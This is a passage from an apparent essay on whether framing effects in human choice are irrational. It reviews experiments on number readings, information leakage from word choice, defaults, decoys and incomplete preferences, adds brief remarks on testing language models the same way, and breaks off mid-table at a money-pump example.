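Another psychologist, David Mandel, directly tested how people read the numbers in three experiments published in 2014. In one, each participant answered both versions of the disease problem, with either "exactly" or "at least" before the numbers in the sure options. The framing effect was large with "at least" and not statistically significant with "exactly".

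In another experiment, Mandel used a story about 600 people stranded in a war zone, where an accurate forecast seemed more plausible. Each participant saw only one version, with about 38 participants per group. With the ordinary wording, 58% chose the sure option when it described lives saved and 26% when it described deaths. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

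Mandel's last experiment compared the usual incomplete descriptions with complete ones, then asked participants whether they had taken the number to mean "at most", "exactly" or "at least". Completing the descriptions removed the framing effect. Among those who saw the usual wording, 64% said they had read it as "at least". Overall, the framing effect appeared among people who reported that reading but not among those who reported "exactly". Mandel concluded that for most people the two sure options describe different events.

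Background information can also affect how people understand the numbers. In 1996, Jou, Shanteau and Harris found that the framing effect disappeared when they explained that the program would save 200 people because there was only enough of a rare medicine for that many. Fisher reports that Mandel later asked people how they understood this version, and they tended to take "200" as a maximum and "400" as a minimum, so the sure option looked equally unappealing under both wordings.

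### Geurts on "good"

The linguist Bart Geurts accepts that the paired sentences are true in the same circumstances, but argues that they can still call for different evaluations. The example in Geurts's *Goodness* is a plane crash in which 200 of 600 passengers survive. Compare these two remarks:

- It's good that 200 people survived.
- It's good that 400 people died.

Most listeners would think that "It is good that 200 people survived the crash" contradicts "It is good that 400 people died in the crash", although 200 people survived if and only if 400 died. Geurts explains this by saying that calling an amount good normally suggests that more of it would be better. Let g(n) be how good it would be for n people to survive. The remark about survivors suggests that g never falls as n rises. The remark about deaths suggests that some larger number of deaths would be better than some smaller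 one, and therefore that g falls somewhere as n rises, so no ranking of outcomes can satisfy both.

The contradiction disappears in "It's good that more than 200 people survived" and "It's good that fewer than 400 people died". "Fewer than" reverses the scale, so both remarks now suggest that more survivors would be better.

*Alternatives in Framing and Decision Making* (Geurts, 2013) applies this idea to framing experiments. Someone who approves of a program under which "400 people will die" seems to imply that more deaths would be even better, so people tend to judge that description negatively. In *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle*, Claus tested the idea on 61 German-speaking students. With ordinary numbers, 64% chose the sure program in the survival version and 43% in the death version. When the sure program promised that "more than 200" would survive or "fewer than 400" would die,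 the shares were 69% and 74%, not a significant difference.

The result supports Geurts, but it fits the lower-bound reading equally well, because "more than 200 survive" and "fewer than 400 die" cover the same range of outcomes.

Geurts presents this work as a defence of human rationality. It does explain why people hesitate to call 400 deaths good, but in the disease problem they only have to pick the better of two programs, not call either one good, and in the death version the gamble mentions deaths as well. If someone understands that 200 people survive under either wording of the sure program, the fact that praising it would sound callous gives them no reason to reject it. Geurts's account therefore seems to explain people's reactions better than it justifies their choices.

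### Does the effect survive "exactly"?

Later experiments have cast doubt on the claim that the framing effect depends on an ambiguous number. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated Mandel's war-zone experiment online with about 98 people in each group, and found a strong framing effect even when the options said "exactly". They also noted that although "exactly" had halved the gap between the two versions in Mandel's experiment, from 32 percentage points to 16, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = .293). With groups of 38, chance could easily produce a change of that size.

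Mandel replied that the two sets of results don't differ significantly either, and found it odd that the participants in the replication hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least". This may mean that many of them paid little attention to the wording.

In 2016, Chick, Reyna and Corbin used Mandel's "exactly" wording and added instructions and questionnaires to make sure that people understood the numbers as exact. The framing effect remained. They explain this by fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce the options to a rough gist that adding "exactly" does not change. In the gain version, the choice becomes one between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favours the sure program. In the loss version, it becomes one between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble.

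Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, found the effect again with the German word for "exactly". Their 52 participants answered both versions, with other tasks in between.

| Test | Sure option chosen, lives saved | Sure option chosen, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mandel, ordinary wording | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel, "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| A colleague's classes over two years, reported by Simmons and Nelson, "exactly" (250 students) | 63% | 25% |
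| Claus and Walch, "exactly" | 52% | 35% |

Claus and Walch also question Mandel's evidence about how people read the numbers. Mandel asked participants immediately after they chose, so they may have picked the reading that justified their choice. In an earlier experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question, and 79% of participants reported an exact reading. These participants showed a framing effect too.

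Another of Claus and Walch's experiments compared "at most" with "up to". Both phrases set a maximum, so "at most 200 saved" could mean fewer than 200 survivors, and "at most 400 die" could mean more than 200. If only the range of possible numbers mattered, both phrases should reverse the usual effect. "At most" did reverse it, with 42% choosing the sure option when it was described in lives saved and 56% when it was described in deaths. "Up to" produced the usual pattern, with 59% and 45% respectively. Participants gave similar estimates of the lowest and highest possible numbers for the two phrases. Their estimates of the most likely number differed only in the death version, so a difference in expected survivors can't explain why "up to 200 saved" attracted more people than "at most 200 saved". Claus and Walch suggest that "at most" draws attention to the people the program will not save.

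### How much of the effect is left

The largest recent test separates the effect of what the sure option mentions from the effect of wording the options as gains or losses. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), DeKay analysed the answers of 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the gamble when it was fully described. The examples use the numbers from the original disease problem.

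| What the sure option mentions | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good part ("200 are saved" or "200 do not die") | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| Both parts | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Only the bad part ("400 are not saved" or "400 die") | 35.2% | 47.5% |

The standard problem compares "200 are saved" with "400 die", and the share choosing the gamble differed by 23.7 points between the two wordings. If the lower-bound reading explained the whole gap, that share would depend on which part of the outcome the sure option mentions, and gain or loss wording would make no difference.

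Choices clearly depend on what the sure option mentions. When it mentions only survivors, gain and loss wording lead to almost the same choices. But when both options are described completely, the loss wording still raises the share choosing the gamble by 9.9 percentage points, and an unstated number of extra survivors can't explain that. Earlier studies had usually found no effect with complete descriptions, but DeKay notes that they typically had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison, which is too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

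"200 are saved" and "400 die" differ in which people they mention and in whether they use gain or loss wording. Averaged over the two orders of making these changes, the change in people mentioned accounts for roughly 17 of the standard effect's 23.7 points, and the change from gain to loss wording accounts for roughly 7.

The evidence does not justify crediting all 17 points to the lower-bound reading. Michael Tombu and Mandel propose that people simply like an option better when its description mentions only good results, and less when it mentions only bad ones. DeKay shows that simple versions of the two theories make identical predictions about these choices. One finding favours Tombu and Mandel's theory. Leaving out part of the gamble's description affected choices nearly twice as much as leaving out part of the sure option's, even though Mandel had found that people are less likely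 to read the gamble's numbers as minimums than the sure option's.

### Money and percentages

The lower-bound reading is much less plausible for money. Suppose an experimenter gives someone $50 and offers a choice between a gamble and a sure result, described either as keeping $20 or as losing $30. The experimenter sets the payment and knows what it is, so Grice's reasoning implies that "keeping $20" means keeping exactly $20. Hardly anyone would expect to keep $30. Every dollar is also either kept or lost, so no dollar corresponds to the person who survives without being saved. Fisher notes that framing effects also occur with money described this way. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, likewise describes the usual pattern as relatively stable across lives and money.

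Ratings of a single object pose a similar difficulty. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher 2020) discusses a basketball player described as having either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his shots. People judge the player more valuable under the first description, though a record of past shots leaves them little to guess. Claus and Walch asked participants whether they would give a project team more money. When told that exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had been successful, 92% approved, compared with 65% when told that exactly 20 had been unsuccessful.

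The lower-bound reading is therefore probably part of why some readers show the effect in the original disease problem, but a poor general explanation of framing. It works best when a sentence forecasts an uncertain outcome and describes only part of it.

Even for those readers, it isn't clear that the reading is correct. Fisher distinguishes whether a choice makes sense given how someone understood the options from whether that understanding was justified. Whether it was justified depends partly on a dispute about number words. On Horn and Levinson's theory, a number word literally means "at least" that number. Richard Breheny holds that it literally means "exactly" that number, and that listeners reach "at least" only with the help of background knowledge. On either theory, a reader needs some reason to set aside the problem's instruction to assume exact estimates.

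Someone who misreads a number makes a different mistake from someone whose preferences depend on the wording. Clearer text will correct the misreading, but it won't stop a preference from changing between descriptions the person already understands.

### Checking what the respondent understood

Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues that we can't conclude anything about human rationality from different responses to two frames that are not equivalent. This supports checking that a respondent took two texts to mean the same thing before calling the respondent's answers inconsistent.

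Experimenters can do much of this by stating each option's whole outcome and adding "exactly" where a number could be read as a minimum. They should also ask respondents what they understood. Claus and Walch had participants fill in the lowest, highest and most likely number of people a program would save. This is more informative than asking them to choose between "exactly" and "at least", and it lets them report an approximate reading. The question should come some time after the choice, so that people are less likely to use their reply to defend that choice. With a language model, an evaluator can ask the question in a separate conversation, where the earlier choice can't influence the answer.

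If a respondent expects 240 survivors under one wording and 160 under the other, choosing differently doesn't by itself show that their preferences are inconsistent. The lower-bound reading can't explain the switch if the respondent expects exactly 200 survivors under both wordings, but they might still have learned something from the speaker's decision to mention deaths instead of survivors.

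## The view that the choice of wording is evidence

A doctor who says that 20% of patients die within five years of a treatment could have said that 80% survive. The patient learns the same survival rate from either sentence, but also learns which sentence the doctor picked. If doctors tend to mention deaths when they think poorly of a treatment, the patient has a reason to be wary of it. Sher and McKenzie built a theory of framing on this point in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) and extended it in a 2008 chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Information leakage is their term for what a speaker's choice between logically equivalent frames reveals about background facts or the speaker's attitudes. If they are right, a listener who responds to a frame may simply be using evidence.

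### What a listener learns from "survival"

Saying "A" and saying "B" are different events, even when A and B are logically equivalent, so they can be evidence for different things. Sher and McKenzie accept that anything that follows from A also follows from B, and that someone who knows A should therefore reach the same conclusions as someone who knows B. But they point out that an experimenter can't convey A to a participant without wording it. The participant knows A only because a speaker said "A", and can draw conclusions from that choice of words as well.

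Let C be a background fact that matters to the choice, such as that a new treatment beats the standard one. Suppose the speaker will say either "A" or "B", and is more likely to say "A" if C is true than if it is false:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C).

Unless the listener was already certain about C, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) then implies that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

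For example, take a patient who thinks there is a 50% chance that the new treatment beats the standard one. Doctors talk about survival 80% of the time if it does and 40% of the time if it doesn't, and otherwise they talk about mortality. The patient should then conclude that

P(better | "survival") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 67%,

P(better | "mortality") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%.

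A patient might be willing to give up the standard treatment only if at least 60% sure that the new one is better. That patient should accept the new treatment after hearing "survival" and refuse it after hearing "mortality", because giving the same answer both times would mean ignoring evidence. But if the doctor had tossed a coin to pick the word, each word would be equally likely whether or not the new treatment was better. The probability that it is better would stay at 50%, so the patient should refuse it in both cases.

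Sher and McKenzie therefore revise the principle of description invariance. Their version requires the same choice only when two descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that the wording used gives a listener no further evidence that bears on the decision. The survival and mortality figures are information equivalent if a coin flip decided which one to present. They are also equivalent for a patient who already knows how the treatment compares with the standard one and what the doctor thinks of it.

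This part of the theory is elementary probability, and it is hard to see how a defender of strict invariance could reject it. How many real framing effects it can justify depends on how people talk and listen.

### How speakers choose their words

McKenzie and the psychologist Jonathan Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to describe a proportion by whichever part is above a reference point, such as its earlier or usual level. They asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. If the cup had been empty before, 88% called it half full, and people were more likely to call it half empty if it had been full. People describing medical treatments also mentioned mortality more often when it was higher than the reference point.

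Sher and McKenzie found the same habit with dice. Each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse, so people would expect about five black results from the first kind and one from the second. The experimenters had secretly weighted some dice towards the minority colour and others towards the majority colour. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by how often it came up black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides.

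The habit isn't limited to English. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, asked 200 Japanese respondents to describe a 500 ml glass that now held 250 ml. Of those who read that the glass had been empty, 40% described it as "half full", compared with 21% of those who read that it had been full.

In their next experiment, 150 people first estimated the amount of water in a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass. They then saw a picture of a glass containing 250 ml, and nothing suggested that the two pictures were connected. Of those who had first seen the nearly empty glass, 52% described the second glass as half full, compared with 33% of those who had first seen the nearly full one. None of the people whose descriptions fitted the reference-point pattern mentioned the first picture when explaining their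 choice of words, so speakers can evidently reveal a reference point without meaning to.

The last two columns of the table apply Bayes' theorem to these figures to estimate how much a listener could learn. They start from a 50% probability that the part in question was above the speaker's reference point.

| Part of the description | Speakers who named it when it was above the reference point | Speakers who named it when it was below | Probability that it was above, if the speaker names it | Probability that it was above, if the speaker names the other part |
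|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black results in three of six rolls | 83% | 36% | 70% | 21% |
| "Half full", after reading about the earlier level | 40% | 21% | 66% | 43% |
| "Half full", after seeing another glass | 52% | 33% | 61% | 42% |

The wording of the dice results is fairly strong evidence, but "half empty" from a Japanese speaker is weak evidence, since most Japanese speakers used it whatever the earlier level. English speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so in English "half empty" is stronger evidence than "half full". To use this evidence well, a listener has to know how speakers of the language usually phrase things.

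A speaker's choice of wording can also reveal their opinion of what they describe. In an earlier study by Duchon and colleagues, participants acting as supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie had participants describe a team to a supervisor, after reading either that it was made up of admired scientists who took on very hard problems or that it was utterly incompetent. Participants completed three sentences, one of which required them to mention either the team's successes or its failures. Both teams had the same success rate, but participants were much more likely to describe the admired team by its successes. The supervisors in the earlier study therefore had some reason to think better of a team when they read about its successes.

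### Whether listeners draw the inference

McKenzie and Nelson also tested listeners. People were more likely to infer that a glass had been full when they read that someone had called it "half empty" rather than "half full". They were also more likely to infer that an old treatment saved fewer people when the new one was described as having a "50% survival rate" rather than a "50% mortality rate". McKenzie and colleagues report that listeners drew a firmer conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full", as they should if English speakers use "half empty" less freely. A replication in Dutch produced the same inferences about cups, and further tests found such inferences with a variety of other words and situations.

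Participants in such studies might guess what the experimenter is looking for. To avoid this, Sher and McKenzie gave people one full cup and one empty cup and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and place a half-full cup on a marked spot. They asked other participants for a half-empty cup. After pouring, both cups held the same amount, so either would do. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full than people asked for a half-full cup. Requests for cups a quarter or three quarters full produced similar results, and questionnaires showed that people hadn't worked out the experiment's purpose.

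None of this proves that such inferences cause framing effects. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested the connection with a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Their first experiment had three groups:

1. The first group read one of the two descriptions and rated how valuable the player would be to a team. They gave higher ratings after reading "made".
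2. The second group read one of the descriptions and estimated how often a typical player scores. They gave lower estimates after reading "made".
3. The third group read the full record, with both the 40% made and the 60% missed. Each person also saw, as background information, the estimate of one member of the second group.

Everyone in the third group saw the player's record in the same words, but they rated him more highly when their background figure came from someone who had read "made". The inference about typical players was enough to reproduce the framing effect. This doesn't show that the first group reasoned this way, since an explicit figure may influence people more than a vague impression that a player is above average.

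The second experiment addresses part of that worry. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what a typical player scores, showed a much smaller framing effect. The same people showed an effect of the usual size when they judged a medical treatment, so they weren't immune to framing in general.

A clearer case comes from an experiment by McKenzie and Mikkelsen on how people test hypotheses. Participants looked for a link between people's genotype, A or B, and their personality, X or Y. Some tested the rule "if a person has personality Y, then that person has genotype B", and others tested the logically equivalent rule "if a person has genotype A, then that person has personality X". Yet when participants saw one person with A and X and another with B and Y, most said that the person whose traits their rule mentioned gave it stronger support.

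Inferring from a hypothesis's phrasing which events are rare is reasonable if people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events, as other experiments suggest they do. Suppose two traits each occur in 1% of people. If the traits are unrelated, 0.01% of people have both. If they always occur together, 1% do, so meeting such a person is 100 times more likely. People with neither trait are almost equally common whether the traits are unrelated (98.01%) or always occur together (99%), so meeting one is very weak evidence either way. When McKenzie and Mikkelsen used real conditions and reminded participants which events were rare, participants no longer had to guess this from the phrasing, and the framing effect virtually disappeared.

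### Defaults, menus and decoys

Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022), in *Even simple framing effects are rational*, argue that ordinary principles of conversation explain many framing effects. Some of the effects they consider involve grammar. "Girls are as good as boys at math" is true exactly when "boys are as good as girls at math" is true, but Chestnut and Markman found that the first sentence implies that boys are probably better. A speaker who means to praise girls can therefore mislead listeners.

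A similar argument applies to procedure invariance, because the way someone asks for a choice can also be informative. For instance, an organ-donor register can count people as donors unless they object, or only if they sign up. Countries that count people as donors by default have far higher donation rates, although everyone has the same two options. Research by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein suggests that people read the default as advice. When donation was the default, participants were more likely to think that policymakers wanted people to donate. They also took automatic enrolment in a retirement plan as a hint about what was financially wise. For organ donation the hint was accurate, since people who favoured donation were more likely to make it the default.

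McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, claim only that such inferences partly explain these effects. If a default works as advice, people should follow it less when they distrust its source. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, cites a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which some players set defaults for others. Players accepted the default 90% of the time when both sides wanted the same result, and 58% when their interests conflicted.

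Defaults also affect what onlookers learn from a choice. Signing up as a donor suggests more commitment than failing to opt out. In five experiments, Leong and colleagues let people choose which default they would face while others watched. People who wanted to send a good signal tended to pick a default they would have to reject. So if someone cares about reputation, the same final option can be worth more under one procedure than another.

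Rankings can also reverse when people judge options separately instead of together. In a problem by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, an employer needs someone to program in an unfamiliar language. One candidate has written 70 programs in it, while the other has written 10 but has better grades. People who see both candidates assign a higher salary to the one with more programs. When each person sees only one candidate, the one with better grades gets the higher salary. Someone who sees a single candidate has little idea whether 70 programs is a lot, so the reversal may not be a true breach of procedure invariance.

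In 2014, Sher and McKenzie tested this explanation with the method that Leong and colleagues later used for basketball. One group saw one or both of the candidates and estimated how much experience was typical. The experimenters gave these estimates to a second group as background information, and each person in that group judged one candidate. The salaries they assigned showed the same reversal. People seem to treat the options in front of them as a sample of what is available.

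The same inference can explain breaches of menu independence. A shopper is choosing between camera X, which is expensive and has a powerful zoom, and camera Y, which is cheaper and simpler. The shop then adds a decoy, a camera slightly worse than Y. A shopper who doesn't know the market may infer from seeing two simple cameras out of three that most people manage without a powerful zoom. Y then becomes a more sensible purchase, even though no one would buy the decoy. Drazen Prelec and colleagues showed in 1997 that inferences from the menu explain at least part of the decoy effect. Müller-Trede and colleagues later extended the idea to some choices that seem to break transitivity, assuming that people remember earlier menus imperfectly.

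Procedure invariance and menu independence therefore need the same revision as description invariance. They apply to an agent only if it learns nothing relevant from the procedure or the menu. For example, a shopper who has studied the whole camera market learns nothing relevant from the decoy, so they can't use it to justify switching cameras.

### The missing account of risky choice

Information leakage explains the disease problem much less well, because that problem describes both programs by lives saved or both by deaths. If "saved" suggests that the speaker approves, it seems to suggest approval of both programs, which gives listeners no reason to prefer the sure one. McKenzie and colleagues say that an explanation would have to identify a background condition that leads speakers to describe both programs as gains and justifies listeners in choosing the sure program. They know of no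 research that has established this.

Sher and McKenzie reported preliminary evidence in 2008. Participants read complete descriptions of both programs, said which they preferred, and then described the programs to an imaginary committee by choosing between "be saved" and "die". Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it by the number saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who began with no idea which program the speaker preferred could infer a 63% chance that it was the sure one after hearing "saved", and a 27% chance after hearing "die".

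But participants tended to use "be saved" for the gamble's good outcome and "die" for its bad one, whatever they preferred. The standard problem instead describes the gamble entirely in terms of people saved or entirely in terms of deaths, and it isn't clear what a speaker reveals by describing it that way. Sher and McKenzie answered "we do not know" when asked whether leakage matters in risky choice.

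Experiments on persuasion raise a further difficulty. People whom Sher and McKenzie told to promote one of the programs used "saved" more often for the sure program than for the gamble. Other experimenters, however, found that speakers clearly preferred positive wording in general when describing risky choices. Judging by listeners' responses, this helped speakers promote the safe option but not the risky one. Their explanation was that a speaker compares the two wordings side by side, whereas a listener hears only one. If speakers prefer positive wording whichever option they favour, that wording gives a listener little reason to choose the safe option.

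Leakage is therefore, at present, a poor defence of switching choices between the two versions of the disease problem. It cannot justify choosing the worse marble lottery, because the respondents who did so knew every payoff and probability.

### Speakers who want to persuade

If a salesperson calls beef "75% lean" 95% of the time, whether or not it is leaner than most, the choice of wording gives the customer no evidence that it is. The customer is equally likely to hear "lean" in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem they should not change their estimate. Speakers with something to sell can make their wording worthless as evidence in this way, and a customer who is still impressed by it is making a mistake.

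People also prefer positive words for reasons that have little to do with what they are describing. In one experiment, 135 Dutch students imagined persuading a friend to choose one used car over another. They could say that the favoured car was better or that the other car was worse, and 66% chose the positive sentence. The figure was 77% when they were asked to recommend the favoured car and 55% when they were asked to recommend against the other. Whether both cars were fairly good or fairly poor made no reliable difference. In a follow-up with more extreme options, 85% chose positive wording when comparing free hotel stays, and 40% did when comparing undeserved punishments for a traffic offence.

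The research teams in Sher and McKenzie's experiment were also extreme, one brilliant and the other hopeless. A speaker's attitude toward ordinary goods may influence the wording too little for a listener to learn much from it.

Leong and McKenzie tested whether listeners adjust when the speaker is an opponent. Seventy-three pairs of students played a game in which the speaker saw two cups of water and described one, the target, by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw neither cup and had to guess whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other. For 16 rounds both players scored when the listener guessed correctly, but for the next 16 the speaker scored when the listener guessed wrong.

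| | Same interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers who used "full" when the target was fuller than the hidden cup | 76% | 58% |
| Speakers who used "full" when the target was emptier | 27% | 60% |
| Listeners who guessed "fuller" after hearing "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listeners who guessed "fuller" after hearing "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Correct guesses | 78% | 54% |

Once speakers' and listeners' interests conflicted, speakers stopped revealing the answer through their wording, and listeners stopped relying on the wording. Under the theory, both should respond this way.

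But the wording of the question may partly explain the good results in the cooperative rounds. Listeners completed the sentence "The target cup is ___ than the hidden cup", so they could succeed just by matching "full" with "fuller". When the experimenters reversed the sentence for another 49 pairs, who had the same interests throughout, the expected code and its opposite were equally common, at 40% each. Averaged over the two forms of the question, pairs used the expected code 53% of the time and the opposite code 26%. People seem to share a convention about "full" and "empty", but it is weaker than the main experiment suggests.

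### When chance picks the frame

Experimenters normally assign frames at random, so the wording in a framing experiment carries no information about the treatment or the beef. Participants seldom know this, so those who treat an experimenter's description like any other aren't being irrational, even if they reach a false conclusion.

Participants respond to a frame even when they know it was chosen at random. Leong and McKenzie told some of 439 students that a computer had randomly determined whether to report a player's shots made or shots missed. They told the others that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording. Both groups rated the player more highly after reading "made 40%" than after reading "missed 60%", and the effect wasn't significantly smaller when the computer had chosen. In another experiment, a friend could read out only the fat percentage of some beef because the lean percentage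 had been torn off the label. The friend's wording affected participants' impressions as much as it did when the whole label was legible.

These results count against the theory, or at least against a generous version of it. Sher and McKenzie's own principle implies that frames a computer picks at random are information equivalent and should lead to the same rating. The results fit more easily with an older explanation, which Holmes and colleagues describe, that a word like "lean" evokes more positive associations. But that explanation does not easily account for the basketball experts, who showed a much smaller effect even though they presumably had much the same associations with "made" and "missed" as everyone else.

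Leong and McKenzie suggest that people make the inference too quickly and automatically for an explicit instruction to stop it. Sher and McKenzie had earlier compared this to seeing a slight smile on the face of someone whose mouth curls upwards because of a nervous disorder. The person may still look happy to someone who knows about the disorder. If this is right, the response comes from a habit that serves people well in most conversations, but it is still a mistake when they know the wording is random.

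Later evidence suggests that listeners are somewhat better at taking the speaker's situation into account. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame sometimes weakened the framing effect, mostly when the same person saw both frames. Making the speaker a competitor weakened it consistently. People apparently find it easier to discount the words of an opponent than those of someone who had no choice of wording.

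Even when the wording is informative, the theory supports only the direction of a framing effect. In the doctor example, hearing "survival" justifies raising the probability from 50% to 67%, and a patient who became almost certain would be overreacting. To check the size of the response, experimenters would need to know how often speakers use each word in each situation, and most framing studies don't measure this.

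### Removing the clue

It is easier to make the wording uninformative. An experimenter can state the usual survival rate alongside the new treatment's rate, so the participant doesn't have to guess how they compare. If the participant might still take the wording as a recommendation, the experimenter can say what the speaker thinks of the treatment, or that the speaker has no opinion. Asking afterwards what a typical treatment achieves shows whether the participant took in the information. The experiments on basketball and hypothesis testing suggest that with people, supplying the missing facts works better than telling them the words were chosen at random.

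The same precautions are appropriate when testing language models, whether or not the models draw these inferences. If a respondent knows the usual rate and has nothing to learn about the speaker's opinion, but still accepts the treatment under one description and refuses it under the other, information leakage can't justify the difference. The respondent may be making an error or may have no settled preference.

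## The view that rational preferences can be incomplete

Someone with no settled preference between two options can choose either without making a mistake. Suppose a buyer picks one laptop when an advertisement emphasizes battery life and another when it emphasizes speed. Both versions list the same facts, and the emphasis tells the buyer nothing new. If the buyer prefers one laptop to the other, one of those choices was a mistake. Otherwise, neither choice was worse by the buyer's own preferences. A framing effect therefore proves that someone made a mistake only if one option must have been better by their own preferences.

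*Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, by Sher and McKenzie, applies this point to description invariance. They argue that even if the wording leaks no information, an agent that switches between two unranked options makes choices that are "frame-dependent but never suboptimal", as long as no other available option is better than either of them.

Complete preferences allow ties, and someone who is exactly indifferent between two options can switch between them as freely as someone who doesn't rank them at all. But a slight improvement to either option breaks a tie, so exact indifference can excuse very few framing effects.

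### Telling a gap from a tie

The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls the lack of a ranking a preferential gap. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other and, as with the hat and the $15, may still have no preference after a dollar is added to one side.

Adding a small improvement to one option can test whether a framing effect comes from exact indifference. Suppose an agent picks the egg over the album under one wording, and picks the album over the egg plus a dollar under another. If its preferences are complete and transitive, at least one of these choices is a mistake, because an album at least as good as the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg alone. An agent with a gap can make both choices without error. So exact indifference can't explain a framing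 effect that persists after a small improvement, but the experimenter still has to find out whether the effect comes from an error or a gap.

### Imprecise values

A gap can arise because the agent's values are only roughly defined. Suppose the buyer scores laptops out of ten for battery life and speed. Battery life matters between two and three times as much as speed, but no exact figure in that range is the right one. For a given weight w, a laptop's total is w × battery life + speed. The buyer prefers one laptop to another if the first has a higher total at every weight from 2 to 3.

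| Comparison (battery life, speed) | Totals at w = 2 | Totals at w = 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) and (4, 6) | 15 and 14 | 20 and 18 | (5, 5) is better |
| (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) | 15 and 15.5 | 20 and 19.5 | Unranked |
| (5, 5) and (4, 7.6) | 15 and 15.6 | 20 and 19.6 | Unranked |
| (4, 7.6) and (4, 7.5) | 15.6 and 15.5 | 19.6 and 19.5 | (4, 7.6) is better |

Raising the speed score from 7.5 to 7.6 improves the option, but it doesn't determine whether the buyer should choose it over (5, 5). The buyer could choose either one because of an advertisement without making a mistake. But choosing (4, 6) over (5, 5) would be a mistake even if an advertisement prompted it, because (4, 6) has a lower weighted total for every weight in the range.

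Sher and McKenzie consider completeness an unreasonable demand, because it implies that a person has an indifference price for every good, exact to any number of decimal places. The economist Robert Aumann questioned completeness in 1962, and the philosopher Joseph Raz did in 1985.

The economist Michael Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* (2025) that economists no longer have a justification for assuming that preferences are complete. Nineteenth-century economists thought that pleasure was the only benefit goods provided, so people could compare any two options by how much pleasure each gave. After the Second World War, economists abandoned this psychology but still assumed that people can rank all options.

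Some gaps in preferences are temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind that can be closed in exactly one way, usually by learning or thinking more. A buyer who hasn't read the battery tests may have no ranking yet, but that is a reason to read them rather than rely on an advertisement. Other gaps never matter. For example, someone who knows which of five options is best doesn't need to rank the other four.

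There is some evidence that people's values are imprecise. In 1999, Bonini and colleagues asked some Italians for the smallest height that makes a man tall, and others for the greatest height at which a man is not tall. The average answers were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm, so people seem to avoid applying either label to a man of 170 cm. Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and McKenzie adapted the task in *Choices without preferences* (2025), asking 470 students to each complete one of four sentences about a university mug.

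| Sentence | Average amount |
|---|---|
| I would sell the mug for any amount above... | $11.23 |
| I would buy the mug for any amount below... | $7.02 |
| I would take the money rather than the mug for any amount above... | $9.50 |
| I would take the mug rather than the money for any amount below... | $7.36 |

People commonly ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Psychologists call this the endowment effect and usually explain it by a dislike of losses. But the students in the last two rows imagined owning nothing, and there was still a gap of more than $2, as one would expect if they were unsure of the mug's value and reluctant to commit within that range of uncertainty. Owning the mug may matter too, since the gap between buying and selling was about twice as large, though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = .079). Because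 each student answered only one question, we can't tell from this study how wide any individual's range is.

### Trading down in two steps

The main argument against preferential gaps is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose the buyer owns laptop A, which scores (4, 7.6). Laptop B scores (5, 5), and A−, a slightly worse version of A, scores (4, 7.5).

1. A dealer offers B in exchange for A. They are unranked, so the buyer may accept.
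2. The dealer offers A− in exchange for B. They are also unranked, so the buyer may accept again.

The buyer now owns A− but could have kept A, which they prefer, even though neither swap went against their preferences. A dealer could make this outcome more likely by talking about battery life before the first swap and speed before the second.

Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing because the buyer's preferences permit each swap without requiring it. The dealer can't rely on a profit, since the buyer may stop after one trade and keep B. But Gustafsson thinks that someone who knowingly ends up with A− has been irrational. He argues that if the preferences are not at fault, one of the choices must be. He blames the swap of A for B, because it could lead to A−, which is worse than A, but not to anything better than A.

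A cautious buyer would accept this reasoning and keep A, but Gustafsson then constructs a longer pump that exploits that caution. In the version below, the buyer again starts with (4, 7.6), and the dealer makes each offer only if the buyer has refused the previous one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | The cautious buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 7.5) | Offer 2 | Accepts |
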